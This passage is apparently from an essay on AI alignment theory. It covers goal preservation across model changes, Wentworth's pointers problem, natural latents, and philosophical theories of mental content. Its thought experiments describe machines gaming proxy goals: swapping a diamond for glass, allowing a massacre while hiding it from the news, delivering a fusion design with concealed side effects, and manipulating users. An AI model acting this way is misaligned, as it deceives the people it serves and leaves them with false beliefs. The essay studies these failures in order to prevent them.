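| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over intact. The other goal was already ambiguous, because the third of four cells is both two steps from the left end and one step from the right. In the longer corridor, those descriptions refer to different cells. The method assigns full value to one and half value to the other, which is a reasonable compromise, but the agent's designers might have wanted something else.

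De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also requires the agent to keep the same sensors and motors, since these are what the two models have in common. This limits which goals it can preserve. Suppose a diamond is in one of two sealed vaults, a button moves it to the other, and nothing the agent sees depends on where the diamond is. Matching "left" in the old model with "left" in the new one, and "right" with "right", preserves every prediction, but so does matching each with its opposite. Nothing in the method favors the first translation, and under the second, an agent that wanted the diamond in the left vault would start keeping it in the right one.

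Researchers have recently studied which quantities are certain to survive a change of theory. *Natural Latents* (2025) considers a variable that explains everything two parts of the world have in common and can be worked out from either part alone. The temperature and density of a gas in a sealed box nearly meet both conditions. Either half of the box is enough to determine them, and once they are known, examining one half gives almost no further information about the other.

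A short argument shows why such a variable survives in the exact case. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the two parts, and let the old variable be $\Lambda = f(X_1) = g(X_2)$. Suppose a new theory has its own variable, $\Lambda'$, that explains everything the parts have in common. Given $\Lambda'$, the parts are independent, so $f(X_1)$ and $g(X_2)$ are too. But both equal $\Lambda$, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. So $\Lambda'$ fixes the value of $\Lambda$, and anyone who understands the new theory could in principle compute $\Lambda$ from $\Lambda'$.

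De Blanc's paper mentions an agent that has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and then learns quantum physics. That goal has a good chance of surviving. However, the guarantee applies only if the old theory predicted the two parts correctly, and it shows that a translation exists without providing one.

### Goals about computations

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (2021) instead define goals in terms that no physical theory can change. They object to the way agents like AIXI describe the world through their own observations. If someone throws a towel over the camera, such an agent will take seriously the idea that the constants of nature change whenever every pixel is black, because this adds very little to the length of its theory. The idea is absurd, since a camera is physically a complicated object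 with no special importance. Requiring each theory to include a translation into, say, paperclips would create a similar problem, because "the constants change when all the paperclips are red" would then be a short addition.

Their hypotheses describe both the physical universe and the output of every program on a fixed list. The physics can vary between hypotheses, but the list stays the same, so Kosoy and Appel define goals by which programs the universe runs and what those programs output. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would be different had the program's output been different. Suppose a lamp would be on with probability 0.9 if a program's output were 1, and with probability 0.2 if it were 0. The difference is 0.7, so the universe runs the program with probability at least 0.7. The agent locates itself by looking for its own source code among the running programs,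 and it should expect to observe the inputs to that code.

To specify a diamond maximizer, designers choose any theory of physics, even an outdated one, in which "diamond" has a clear meaning. The agent's goal is for the universe to run the computations that make up a history containing a lot of diamond according to that theory. This goal would remain well defined even if the agent learned that atoms are really patterns in quantum fields. Kosoy and Appel do not know how to extend the construction to a theory that involves chance.

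The approach also assumes that only computations matter. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2022), Kosoy accepted that for such an agent "there is no difference between a thing and a simulation of the thing." A sufficiently detailed simulation of a diamond would therefore satisfy the agent's goal. A picture would not, so the goal isn't observation-based. But the agent could still let a thief take the diamond and simulate another, which is not what its owners wanted.

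Other assumptions come from infra-Bayesianism, the theory of uncertainty that the approach builds on. An agent smaller than the universe cannot hold a complete and exact description of the universe, so it works with a set of probability distributions and prepares for the worst one. In the original version, the agent can never be certain that a program is not running, because a closer look at the physics might always reveal that it is. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it cannot usefully want a program not to run, even one that amounts to a person suffering. It must also regard the destruction of everything as the worst possible outcome. Kosoy told Filan that this was the most controversial part of the framework.

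*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the restriction by changing how the agent infers which programs are running. In exchange, an agent that narrows down its beliefs about physics and computation can end up with possibilities it had not considered before. According to the post, the biggest remaining gap is the lack of a learning theory, because nobody has yet proved that these agents would learn to do well. Even the guarantees researchers hope for would assume that the agent's memory is uncorrupted. Work on the parent theory continues, for example in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026).

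### What a goal about sense data would keep

An agent with a goal about its observations would avoid this problem. As de Blanc points out, the possible sequences of sensor readings stay the same when the agent replaces its model, so a utility function on them is always defined. If AIXI-atomic's goal had been to obtain pictures of diamonds, it would have sought the same pictures after discovering quantum mechanics. None of the proposals above makes a goal about the world equally secure. A goal about the world can even refer to something that doesn't exist, as in Pärnpuu's example of a system told to find the sister of someone who has no sister.

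The stability lasts only while the agent keeps the same sensors, because scores for one camera's images do not cover the images from a sharper camera. The scores also do not change when the agent learns more about the world.

Suppose the diamond machine's first model contains only one kind of clear, sparkling stone. Its designers calculate the probability that the diamond is present after each possible history and store the results as a permanent table of scores. A history that ends with such a stone in front of an untouched camera scores 1. Later the machine learns about glass. It could now swap the diamond for a glass copy that no thief would want, and this plan would score 1, compared with 0.9 for guarding the real stone. The machine's new model represents the copy as glass, but the scores in the table stay the same.

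The collapse claim relied on a match between a goal about the diamond and a function of the history. That match therefore lasts only while the model stays fixed, and when the model improves, the machine needs a new function. A defender of the claim can correctly reply that the new model also depends on the history, so a single, more complicated function could cover every model the machine will ever have. But to write that function, someone would first have to decide how the goal carries over from each model to the next, which requires solving the ontology identification problem.

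## Ghosts and strangers: the pointers problem

A machine also needs a translation between models if its task is to pursue somebody else's goal, because the person and the machine may not divide the world into the same things. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) describes two features of human values that are hard to reconcile. People want strangers they will never meet to actually be happy, not just to look happy, so their values seem to depend on how the world really is. But people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, and they value high-level things such as people, trees and cars. These are latent variables in a person's model, and the model can be wrong about which things exist. Someone who cares about ghosts wants them to actually be happy too, but if there are no ghosts, it is hard to say what a machine should do to help.

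Wentworth calls such variables pointers because they seem, to the person who has them, to refer to things in the outside world. The *pointers problem* is to work out what, if anything, in the world or in another agent's model corresponds to a given latent variable, and what "corresponds" means. Philosophers have their own accounts of how an inner state comes to refer to something, but Wentworth wants an answer precise enough to use as a machine's objective.

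### Values that nobody ever computes

Wentworth represents the person as an ideal Bayesian agent whose causal model is a Bayesian network of variables $X$. The agent sets its action $X_a$ to the value $x_a$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[u(X) \mid do(X_a = x_a)].$$

The "do" means the agent sets the action itself, so the calculation counts the action's effects but does not treat the action as evidence about its causes. Almost everything in $X$ is latent. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

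The agent's model has to represent a world much larger than the agent's memory. Wentworth handles this with "lazy" evaluation, a programming technique in which a short program can define an infinite list but compute only the entries it needs. Similarly, the agent stores rules for generating variables and computes only those that affect its decision. Suppose that $u(X) = \sum_i f_i(X_i)$, with one term for each person alive, and that a decision affects only the third person. The agent can compare the values of $f_3$ under each option without calculating the other eight billion terms, so its utility can depend on people it has never thought about.

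The utility $u(X)$ can therefore differ forever from the agent's estimate, $\mathbb{E}[u(X)]$. In a later comment, Wentworth imagines people paying someone to engrave a few names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If a technician removed the plaque just before launch, the people who paid would not have got what they wanted, though they might never find out.

One commenter doubted that anyone cares about more than their own estimates. If a friend hides their depression for a year and then reveals it, the revelation hurts, so perhaps people value the truth only because illusions tend to break. This doesn't easily explain the plaque, since nothing is ever likely to break that illusion. Another commenter pointed out how little most people give to the distant poor. That suggests people care much less about strangers than about themselves, but still care somewhat about people they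 never see.

These weights are hard to measure from behavior. Suppose an agent can give one dollar to any one of four people. Its choice reveals only who ranks first, which leaves six of the 24 possible rankings and doesn't show how much more the agent values one person's happiness than another's. If the agent cannot affect someone, its choices reveal nothing about how much it values that person's happiness.

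### Keeping atrocities out of the news

Wentworth's main example is a machine that learns what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. Some of these worlds include a genocide in an obscure country. The machine has not yet learned that this matters, so it does not draw attention to the killings. The person ranks a world low when a picture happens to show mass graves, usually in a news broadcast, but otherwise sees no sign of the killings and ranks the world normally. The machine concludes that people want to avoid mass graves in the news.

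To illustrate the problem, suppose that ordinary life is worth 10 and a massacre subtracts 100. Preventing the massacre costs money that would otherwise improve life by 1. The person believes that 1% of ordinary-looking worlds conceal a massacre, so they subtract 1 from the apparent value of every ordinary-looking world.

| What the machine does | What the pictures show | Person's estimate | True value |
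|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents the massacre | Ordinary life | 9 | 10 |
| Allows it, with news coverage | Slightly richer life, mass graves | −89 | −89 |
| Allows it, without news coverage | Slightly richer life | 10 | −89 |

A machine that maximizes the person's estimate allows the massacre and keeps it out of the news. The person's 1% may be accurate for worlds in general, but the machine picks the world with the highest estimate, and it can provide the extra prosperity only if it doesn't prevent the massacre. The earlier result that estimates match the truth on average required an agent whose probabilities took account of how its evidence came about. This person's probabilities don't take account of why the machine chose the world in the pictures.

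Nobody in the example intends to deceive anyone, and the harm comes entirely from the gap between $\mathbb{E}[u(X)]$ and $u(X)$. Anyone who applies the collapse claim to people has to say that the machine gave this person exactly what they wanted. But as Wentworth points out, calling the estimate wrong assumes that $u(X)$ has a true value, which is in doubt when a variable might refer to nothing.

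### Ranking actions instead of pictures

The machine could instead list the actions open to it and ask the person to rank them. A photograph of a world can leave out a massacre, but a person who knew what the machine was about to do could work out the consequences. The machine would then use the person's model to calculate and maximize $\mathbb{E}[u(X) \mid do(X_{AI} = x_{AI})]$, since $u$ has a definite meaning only in that model.

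This would work for a person with unlimited computing power and an accurate model that could represent each of the machine's actions. Real people can't trace all the effects of a complicated plan, and their models may be wrong about the effects they do trace. Suppose the machine offers to move money from a border patrol to road building. Unless the person foresees that this would allow a massacre the patrol was preventing, they will rate the plan 10, as before, and it will again beat the alternative. The person's model might not be able to represent some actions at all. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering as described to a premodern thinker.

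It's also unclear what would make a model accurate. People usually judge a model by how well it predicts observations, but here it also has to be right about latent variables, some of which may not correspond to anything real. If the machine plans with the person's model, it may predict badly, but a better model of its own may contain nothing that the person's utility function applies to.

### How much depends on the ghosts

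Several readers thought the ghosts were harmless. If ghosts don't exist, a machine that tries to please them will waste some effort, as the person does, and the person's other goals will be unaffected. One reader suggested that the machine do whatever would make ghosts happy if they were real.

This is a good answer when a person's utility is a sum such as $f_{family} + f_{ghosts}$. Learning that there are no ghosts makes the second term the same for every plan, and the person goes on protecting their family. Abram Demski therefore made the example harder by describing a society in which people justify honesty, hard work and not murdering their relatives by saying that these things please the ghosts of their ancestors. If utility consisted only of the ancestors' happiness, learning that there are no ghosts would make every plan score the same, as happened with the diamond maximizer once it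 had ruled out a world of basic atoms.

Even then, the person's beliefs might already determine how they would react to the news, so the machine could infer that reaction and act on it. Demski's final version rules this out too. In it, the person would eventually settle on something else to believe, but does not now trust that it would be good. They would want to think it over with better information and more wisdom. The problem is then partly one of moral philosophy, and no formula for matching variables will solve it.

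Even in the easy version, people who light incense for ghosts may also do it to fit in, or because they like incense. Since no ghost causes the behavior, something else must, and another commenter thought some of these other causes might themselves be worth counting as values.

### A helper without the concept

Demski's other example is depression, which many psychologists think is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. People talk about it as if it were a single hidden condition that causes the symptoms. With five symptoms, a model that links each pair directly needs ten links, while a model with one hidden cause needs five. The hidden cause is a convenient simplification, but anyone who takes it literally believes in a sixth fact that could in principle vary while the symptoms stayed the same.

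Statisticians have argued about this for decades. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes both Brian Everitt's 1984 warning that a latent variable adds nothing to the observations and the model that specifies it, and his concession that such variables can be extremely helpful. (This is not the Everitt who studied reward tampering.) If the warning is right, someone who wants to end depression, and not just its symptoms, has a goal that refers to nothing.

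Suppose people want a machine to end depression, and the machine understands all the symptoms and their links but has no variable for depression. It could aim to convince people that depression has been cured, which would repeat the failure with the news. It could adopt their cruder model, but then it would be no better at treating depression than they are. Wentworth would have it look for the best translation between the two models. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and that the machine should then recognize this instead of using the least bad one.

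Demski proposes that a machine should pursue people's values using models that people themselves believe track what they care about. People can believe that someone else's estimate tracks a variable in their own model without understanding how the estimate is made. A patient, for example, might trust a leading psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed they are more than their own, without understanding the psychiatrist's theory. The machine's estimate has to correlate with the truth as people conceive it. If it only had to correlate with people's estimates, the machine could succeed by fooling them.

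This depends on people judging correctly which experts to trust, and it might be easier for a machine to win their trust than to deserve it. Demski's proposal at least explains how a goal can be about something that the person understands poorly and the machine describes in other terms.

### Other problems under the same name

Demski distinguishes several further problems that readers had treated as one. They all matter because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once someone optimizes for it. So an approximately correct utility function may not be good enough under strong optimization.

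One problem is that people can evaluate only small parts of the world, while their values seem to cover all of it. We therefore need to define what it would mean for a person to evaluate the whole world. The hidden massacre illustrates this problem, because the person understands what a massacre is and would object if they saw one.

Another problem is that behavior fits too many combinations of values and beliefs. A person who keeps buying ice cream might like it and choose well, or might hate it and reliably choose against their own interests. According to a result by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, preferring simple explanations does not solve this. A commenter replied that hating ice cream while reliably buying it makes no sense psychologically, since whatever makes someone reliably buy ice cream just is a liking for it. Demski responds that people often do recognize what others want,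 so they must have prior knowledge that designers could try to give a machine.

A final hard problem is wireheading, in which a machine manipulates the people it serves. Designers could tell it to serve only a person's current values, but it would then be as inconsistent over time as the person is. They could also have it plan as if its words had no influence on the person's values, but its plans may then make no sense. In Demski's example, Sally and Ben are in the same room, hear the same messages and are equally easy to sway. If the machine has to assume that Sally can't be swayed, it will plan for the two to react differently when they will in fact react alike.

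### Translating a utility function

A review of Wentworth's essay, by the same writer as the post on imperceptible rewards, restates the problem as translating a utility function from the user's model into the machine's. The reviewer thought the problem was important but not very new, since de Blanc had already raised it for a single agent that changes its model. The reviewer also thought the essay failed to account for the fact that users learn. People don't have one fixed model, so their utility function has to make sense under every hypothesis they might come to believe.

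The reviewer suggests starting with a loose model that names the things a person cares about but leaves open much of how they behave. Each detailed hypothesis then comes with a map $\iota$ from its own states to states of the loose model, and the reward in state $s$ is $R(\iota(s))$. For example, the loose model might contain people who are happy or unhappy. One hypothesis could make them out of atoms and another out of fields, as long as each specifies which of its states contain a happy person. The price is that the agent can never accept a theory without such a map, and so can never discover that the things it cares about do not exist. (Kosoy and Appel's red paperclips illustrate a further danger, that theories which must mention a concept can give it an absurd role in physics.)

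Demski and the reviewer agree that the machine should adopt the person's prior beliefs along with their utility function. Even with a perfect copy of the utility function, a machine could make plans that the person had good reason to reject if it believed something the person did not trust, such as that the moon was made of blue cheese. If the person does trust the machine's way of learning, a machine with the person's prior would trust it too, so adopting the prior loses nothing. Demski means the prior that people would endorse on reflection, since their actual beliefs are often a mess.

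According to the reviewer, a machine with the same prior and goals as the person can still be more capable, because it can have different sensors and different actions, including the use of a powerful computer.

### Understanding a request and acting on it

The most practical objection in the comments was that an advanced AI will understand English, so a person can identify the variable in its model that corresponds to happiness just by saying "happiness". Wentworth replied that the existence of a matching variable doesn't give anyone a way to make the machine act on it. Suppose trainers have built a machine to maximize how often someone presses a button, and this person promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power generator. The machine may know exactly what the person means and still deliver a design with side effects that the person won't notice until after pressing the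 button.

The commenter thought this was a different problem. An alien could learn to understand human happiness perfectly through conversation and still not care about it, which seems to have little in common with a child believing in ghosts. What it would take to make the alien care also depends on the alien. One might obey commands, while another might need reward training or brain surgery. Wentworth answered that each method involves the same subproblem of specifying the intended thing and nothing else. The commands have to cover everything the alien wouldn't guess, the rewards must not favor an easier substitute, and the surgeon has to find the right neurons.

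A later commenter argued that language models had already largely solved the problem, because a robot that runs on one will pass the butter when asked. This is good evidence that trained systems can have counterparts of many everyday concepts, which was far from obvious in 2020. It is weaker evidence about what training makes them pursue, because the robot would pass the butter whether its goal was to deliver the butter or to satisfy the person who asked.

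Another commenter denied that people have a single set of true values to point at. The commenter argued that one can describe a person's values in many ways, depending on how one models the person, just as one can approximate pi with 22/7, which is easy to remember, or 355/113, which is more precise. Wentworth agreed that this is true if one views a person purely as a physical system. But when an engineer writes a utility function into a robot, "the utility function I wrote" refers to one definite thing, even if observers could attribute other goals to the robot's circuits. Wentworth thinks "my values" could be definite in the same way. The comparison helps only if people contain something that plays the role of the engineer's code.

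### When another model must contain a counterpart

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and David Lorell look for mathematical conditions that would guarantee that a translation exists. They also offer some evidence that minds tend to form similar concepts. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear it. Researchers have also found apparent counterparts of human concepts inside neural networks.

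Suppose that a person and a machine assign the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different latent variables, $\Lambda^A$ for the person and $\Lambda^B$ for the machine. Both variables must satisfy *mediation*, so that the two parts are independent once the variable is known:

$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \lambda).$$

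A natural latent, such as the temperature of the gas in the sealed box, also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that either part alone determines it. The main theorem in *Natural Latents* is that the person can be sure $\Lambda^A$ is a function of $\Lambda^B$, whatever variable the machine uses, if and only if $\Lambda^A$ is a natural latent.

The diamond maximizer's case already showed why the conditions are sufficient. They are also necessary, because the machine could use $X_1$ itself as its latent variable. Mediation would then hold trivially, since $X_2$ gives no further information about $X_1$ once $X_1$ is known. The machine could also use $X_2$ for the same reason. A variable guaranteed to be a function of whatever latent variable the machine uses must therefore be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

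*Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an earlier essay, gives an example. Alice draws random green and purple lines, then sends Bob a copy with only the green ones. Bob adds purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent over the two pictures because anyone can read them off either picture, and the two sets of purple lines are unrelated.

Suppose there is also a ghost whose mood leaves no trace on the paper. A person could use the green lines and the ghost's mood together as a latent variable, and it would still satisfy mediation. But nobody can work out the mood from the pictures. A machine that tracks only the green lines predicts both pictures just as well, and nothing in its model corresponds to the ghost. The theorem guarantees that the machine's model has a counterpart for the lines, but not for the mood.

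A stranger's happiness is a harder case. Let $X_1$ be the stranger's face and $X_2$ their diary. The stranger can force a smile, so the face doesn't determine whether they are happy, and redundancy fails. Mediation probably fails too, because other things, such as illness, can affect both the face and the diary. Happiness might still come close to meeting both conditions with better-chosen observables. The theorem doesn't require the person ever to see these observables, only that the person and the machine would make the same predictions about them.

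### Approximate counterparts

Exact natural latents are rare. They exist only if the two parts always agree on some quantity and are otherwise independent. Wentworth and Lorell therefore prove an approximate version, which measures the remaining uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a variable $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation with an error of $\varepsilon_{med}$, and another variable $\Lambda'$ satisfies redundancy with an error of $\varepsilon_{red}$, then

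$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{med} + 2\varepsilon_{red}.$$

The left-hand side is the average uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains once $\Lambda$ is known.

In their worked example, Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000 flips each. The coin's bias is unknown, with all biases equally likely beforehand. She wants to know the winning side, meaning the side that came up more often in the first batch. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. Carol can find the winning side by counting the first batch, or infer it from the second with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. By the theorem, an agent whose model contains only the bias can determine the winning side to within about 0.12 bits.

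Nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins whose chance of heads is within about 0.03 of one half, which make up 6% of the possibilities. If a coin is exactly fair, its bias gives no clue to the winner, so the uncertainty is close to a full bit. This matters if an agent can choose the coin. The theorem limits the average error, weighted by how likely both agents think each situation is. But a machine that acts on a translated goal will look for situations that the goal rates highly, and the translation may be poor there, as it was in the world with the hidden massacre.

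Wentworth and Lorell also tried to show that their definition is less restrictive than it looks. An older version allowed a natural latent to contain random noise, so neither part had to determine it fully. They argued in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (August 2025) that whenever a noisy natural latent approximately exists, one without noise does too. They then found an invalid step they could not repair, and announced a new proof only about a year later. The error did not affect the translation theorem. The result matters mainly in practice, because noisy natural latents are easier to detect in data.

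### What a guarantee of translation leaves open

We could be sure that a counterpart exists without knowing where it is in the machine's model. Wentworth and Lorell say that two agents who want to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. The machine would also have to use the counterpart in its own goal. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* warns that it is not enough for a machine to keep track of "quoted human concepts". This is Demski's distinction between using a word and mentioning it. For example, a machine could have a perfect variable for what people call happiness and a goal that has nothing to do with it.

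It is also unclear whether the things people value most are natural latents. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) objects that the standard examples are gases, dogs and biased coins, and very rarely anything like friendship or goodness. One reader of that essay doubted whether even chairs qualify, because they vary so much physically and may share only the fact that one person can sit on them. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth describes natural latents as a first foothold. They specify what information a good summary of a system must contain, but leave largely open how to represent that information and what laws it follows.

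A commenter under *The Plan* objected that love, humor and probably consciousness may be natural concepts for minds built like human ones but not for an AI. How people's values develop as they learn and reflect may depend on the same details of the human mind. Wentworth thinks people have talked about their concepts for so long that they have probably found words for all the basic types, which would be strange if the concepts were not natural. This is some evidence that the concepts translate between people, but people have similar brains. In *… Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?*, Lorell accepts that if human concepts are unnatural in some important way, the hypothesis behind the work is false.

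## The frog and the fly: what makes an inner state about a distant thing?

A person's goal has to be about something before anyone can translate it into a machine's model. Philosophers call this *intentionality*, and they often illustrate it with a frog. When anything small, dark and moving passes in front of a frog's eyes, certain cells in its brain become active and the frog shoots out its tongue. Often the thing is a fly. The cells' activity might represent a fly, frog food, a small dark moving thing, or a pattern on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye.

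The diamond machine raises the same question, since its "diamond present" variable is only a pattern in a memory chip. According to Godfrey-Smith's *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, this work aims to show how states inside a purely physical agent could represent the outside world as a matter of objective fact, and not just because an observer finds that description convenient.

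Garson distinguishes two problems about the frog in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*. The vertical problem is which property the frog's state represents the object in front of it as having, such as being a fly, food, or a small dark thing. People who disagree about this all accept that the state is about that object. The *distality problem* is why the state is about that object rather than something nearer, such as the retina. Philosophers call causes near the sensor proximal and causes further back distal.

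### Every object acts through something nearer

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives a standard objection. Someone sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Because the paper caused the cat thought, the theory implies that the thought represents cats or crumpled paper, and so the person has made no mistake. The theory therefore fails to explain representation, because it doesn't allow for error.

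The distality problem would remain even if nobody ever made such mistakes. Light from the fly forms an image on the frog's retina, the retina sends signals along the optic nerve, and the brain cells fire. Each event causes the next, so the cells respond to the retinal image just as much as to the fly.

Measuring how much the cells "know" about each cause makes matters worse. Let $C$ be the presence of a fly, $P$ the pattern on the retina and $R$ the response of the cells. If the fly affects the cells only through the retina, then

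$$I(C;R) \le I(P;R),$$

where $I$ is the information, in bits, that one quantity carries about another. Suppose that a fly is present half the time, that the retina registers its presence or absence correctly 90% of the time, and that the cells match the retina 90% of the time. The cells then match the fly only 82% of the time ($0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1$). They carry 0.53 bits about the retina and 0.32 bits about the fly. A theory that assigns each state the cause it carries most information about will therefore choose the retina, for the same reason that the finger on the button predicted reward better than the apricot did. It will then prefer the optic nerve to the retina. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that recent theories of this kind still pick out causes at the wrong distance.

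### Bacteria that follow a magnet

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to fix the informational approach by adding functions. Most of these philosophers define a thing's function as whatever earlier things of its kind did that led natural selection, or a similar process such as learning, to keep them. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because only the pumping helped animals survive. A damaged heart that cannot pump still has this function. *Teleosemantics* is the family of theories that use functions to explain what mental states are about. These theories can explain error because something can have a function and fail to perform it.

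Dretske says that one thing *indicates* another if, under certain background conditions, the first never occurs without the second. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, but it would stop doing so if people made doorbells out of nuts, so that squirrels began to ring them. A state *represents* whatever it has the function of indicating. It can be wrong because it may occur without the thing it is supposed to indicate.

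Dretske then found a difficulty with this proposal. Certain ocean bacteria cannot tolerate oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downward to the north, so the bacteria reach the oxygen-poor sediment at the bottom by swimming north along it. A person with a bar magnet can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. The bacteria have made a mistake if the function of their magnets is to indicate oxygen-poor water, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Their ancestors found oxygen-poor water by following the field, so their evolutionary history supports both descriptions.

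If the bacteria could also find such water by sensing how dark it is, their state might still represent only nearby stimuli, "magnetic north or dim light". Dretske's solution was to require an animal that can keep learning new cues. Garson illustrates this with a kangaroo rat that recognizes rattlesnakes by sight and sound and can learn to recognize them by smell. No fixed list of stimuli covers every way the rat could come to detect a snake, but the snake stays the same throughout.

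The philosopher Barry Loewer objected that an animal stops learning when it dies, so the list of cues it has learned is eventually complete. Garson answers that content depends on a mechanism the whole species shares. Its function is to respond to whatever cues an individual learns, so no particular list gives the content. A harder problem for Dretske is that animals seem to see objects using abilities they were born with. If distal content requires learning, innate perception does not have it. Dretske later stopped requiring learning for a state to have content, but then had no explanation of how innate perception represents anything beyond the retina.

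### What the user of a signal needs

Ruth Millikan starts from the systems that use a signal. A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive for cover. Millikan asks what had to be true for diving to help beavers in the past. There had to be danger, so the splash represents danger, even when a nervous beaver slaps the water for no reason. The splash only had to be right often enough to be useful, whereas Dretske's definition of indicating would require it to be reliable.

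The frog's prey-catching system uses the signal from its eyes. That system helped the frog's ancestors survive only when there was food where they snapped, so Millikan concludes that the signal means "frog food there". The same reasoning applies to the bacteria. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of course notes, gives the content of their magnets as roughly "this way is away from the poisonous oxygen". This also fits similar bacteria in the southern hemisphere, which swim toward magnetic south, the direction that leads downward there. The two groups swim in opposite magnetic directions, but Millikan's theory gives their signals the same meaning.

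This only seems to solve the distality problem. A frog can't live on retinal images, but frogs in the past could catch a fly only if light from it reached their eyes and formed an image, so a full explanation of their success would mention the light and the image too. Critics raise a similar worry about oxygen and gravity, without which no frog would have caught anything. Millikan can reply that only conditions that vary with the signal belong to its content, which rules out gravity but not the retinal image. Snapping also helped only if the fly wasn't infected and no crow was nearby, and it seems absurd to include all of these conditions in what the frog's inner state is about.

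### What the senses respond to

Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the signal and asks what natural selection favored it for responding to. The frog's visual system responds to things that are small, dark and moving. It has never been able to detect nutrition, so natural selection can't have favored it for doing that. For Neander, then, the state represents something small, dark and moving. Toads have cells that respond to small, elongated objects moving lengthwise, such as worms. Balthazar explains in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* that these cells respond just as well to cardboard moving the same way, and that they don't respond to food that lacks these features.

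This theory still allows mistakes. A frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will mistakenly try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs, though neither is small and dark. But on this theory, a healthy frog that snaps at a drifting speck of dirt has seen it correctly, whereas according to Millikan it has misrepresented the dirt as food.

Neander's answer to the distality problem is that the frog responds to the retinal image as a means of responding to the object, not the other way around. Even when natural selection has favored both responses, the frog's inner state represents the object, because responding to the image serves the response to the object.

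Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, accepts most of Neander's theory but argues that this rule can pick a cause that is too distant. Suppose that toads need potassium, that a certain insect turns red when it has eaten some, and that toads evolved to snap at these insects only when they are red. The toads respond to the red color as a means of responding to the potassium, so Neander's rule makes their visual state about potassium. But Neander wanted her theory to imply that perception represents only what an animal can see on an object's surface. A rule that traces the causal chain back from the retina therefore also needs a condition that stops it at the right place.

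### Seeing one size through many images

Schulte's own solution relies on *perceptual constancy*, which the philosopher Tyler Burge has made central to recent discussions of perception. A tennis ball flying toward you seems to stay the same size, although its image on your retina grows rapidly. In Schulte's example, a toad's cells respond in the same way to an object 1 cm high whether it takes up 2° of the toad's field of view or 32°. An object of that size is present every time the cells respond, while the retinal pattern varies, so Schulte concludes that the cells' state represents the object.

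Burge does not derive content from biological functions. Schulte (2015), in *Perceptual representations*, doubts that Burge's alternative is coherent and combines constancy with a theory like Neander's. Schulte adds two conditions to rule out the remaining candidates for what the toad's state represents. The first is that the content must be the most natural cause, meaning the one least like a list of alternatives, which excludes "this retinal pattern or that one or that one". The second is that when two causes are equally natural, the more immediate one is the content, which excludes the potassium. Under these conditions, the toad sees a red speck.

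Garson objects that the naturalness requirement is an arbitrary fix, whereas Dretske gets the same result from some animals' ability to learn new cues. Garson also points out that constancy is only one way that many different stimuli can lead to one state. Another is a rat's ability to recognize a snake by sight, sound or touch. Since both sides agree that the toad sees the insect, Garson treats the choice between "red" and "rich in potassium" as an example of the vertical problem. In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) replies that these criticisms fail and that Garson's version of Dretske's theory faces two problems, one empirical and one about how response functions change.

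Balthazar's objection to Schulte concerns how constancy works. The eye receives only the light a surface reflects, which depends on how much light falls on the surface and what fraction of it is reflected. A white sheet in dim light can therefore send the eye exactly as much light as a gray sheet in bright light. One simple way to tell them apart is to assume that the lighting is even and that the brightest patch in view is white. The table shows how a visual system using this rule handles two surfaces, one that reflects all the light and one that reflects half.

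| Lighting | Light from the white surface | Light from the gray surface | Surface that looks white |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 on both | 6 | 3 | The white one |
| 3 on both | 3 | 1.5 | The white one |
| 3 on the white surface, 9 on the gray one | 3 | 4.5 | The gray one |

In the first two rows, the white surface keeps looking white although the light from it falls by half, which is an example of constancy. Schulte would say that the experience represents a white surface because no particular amount of light is common to both cases. But in both cases, the patch of light from the white surface is the brightest. This nearer cause is present every time the experience correctly represents a white surface, so it passes Schulte's test as well as the surface does. Balthazar expects more realistic mechanisms to have the same weakness, since they too must rely on some stable feature of the incoming light.

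In the third row, the viewer is suffering an illusion if the experience represents a white surface, but is right if it represents the brightest patch of light.

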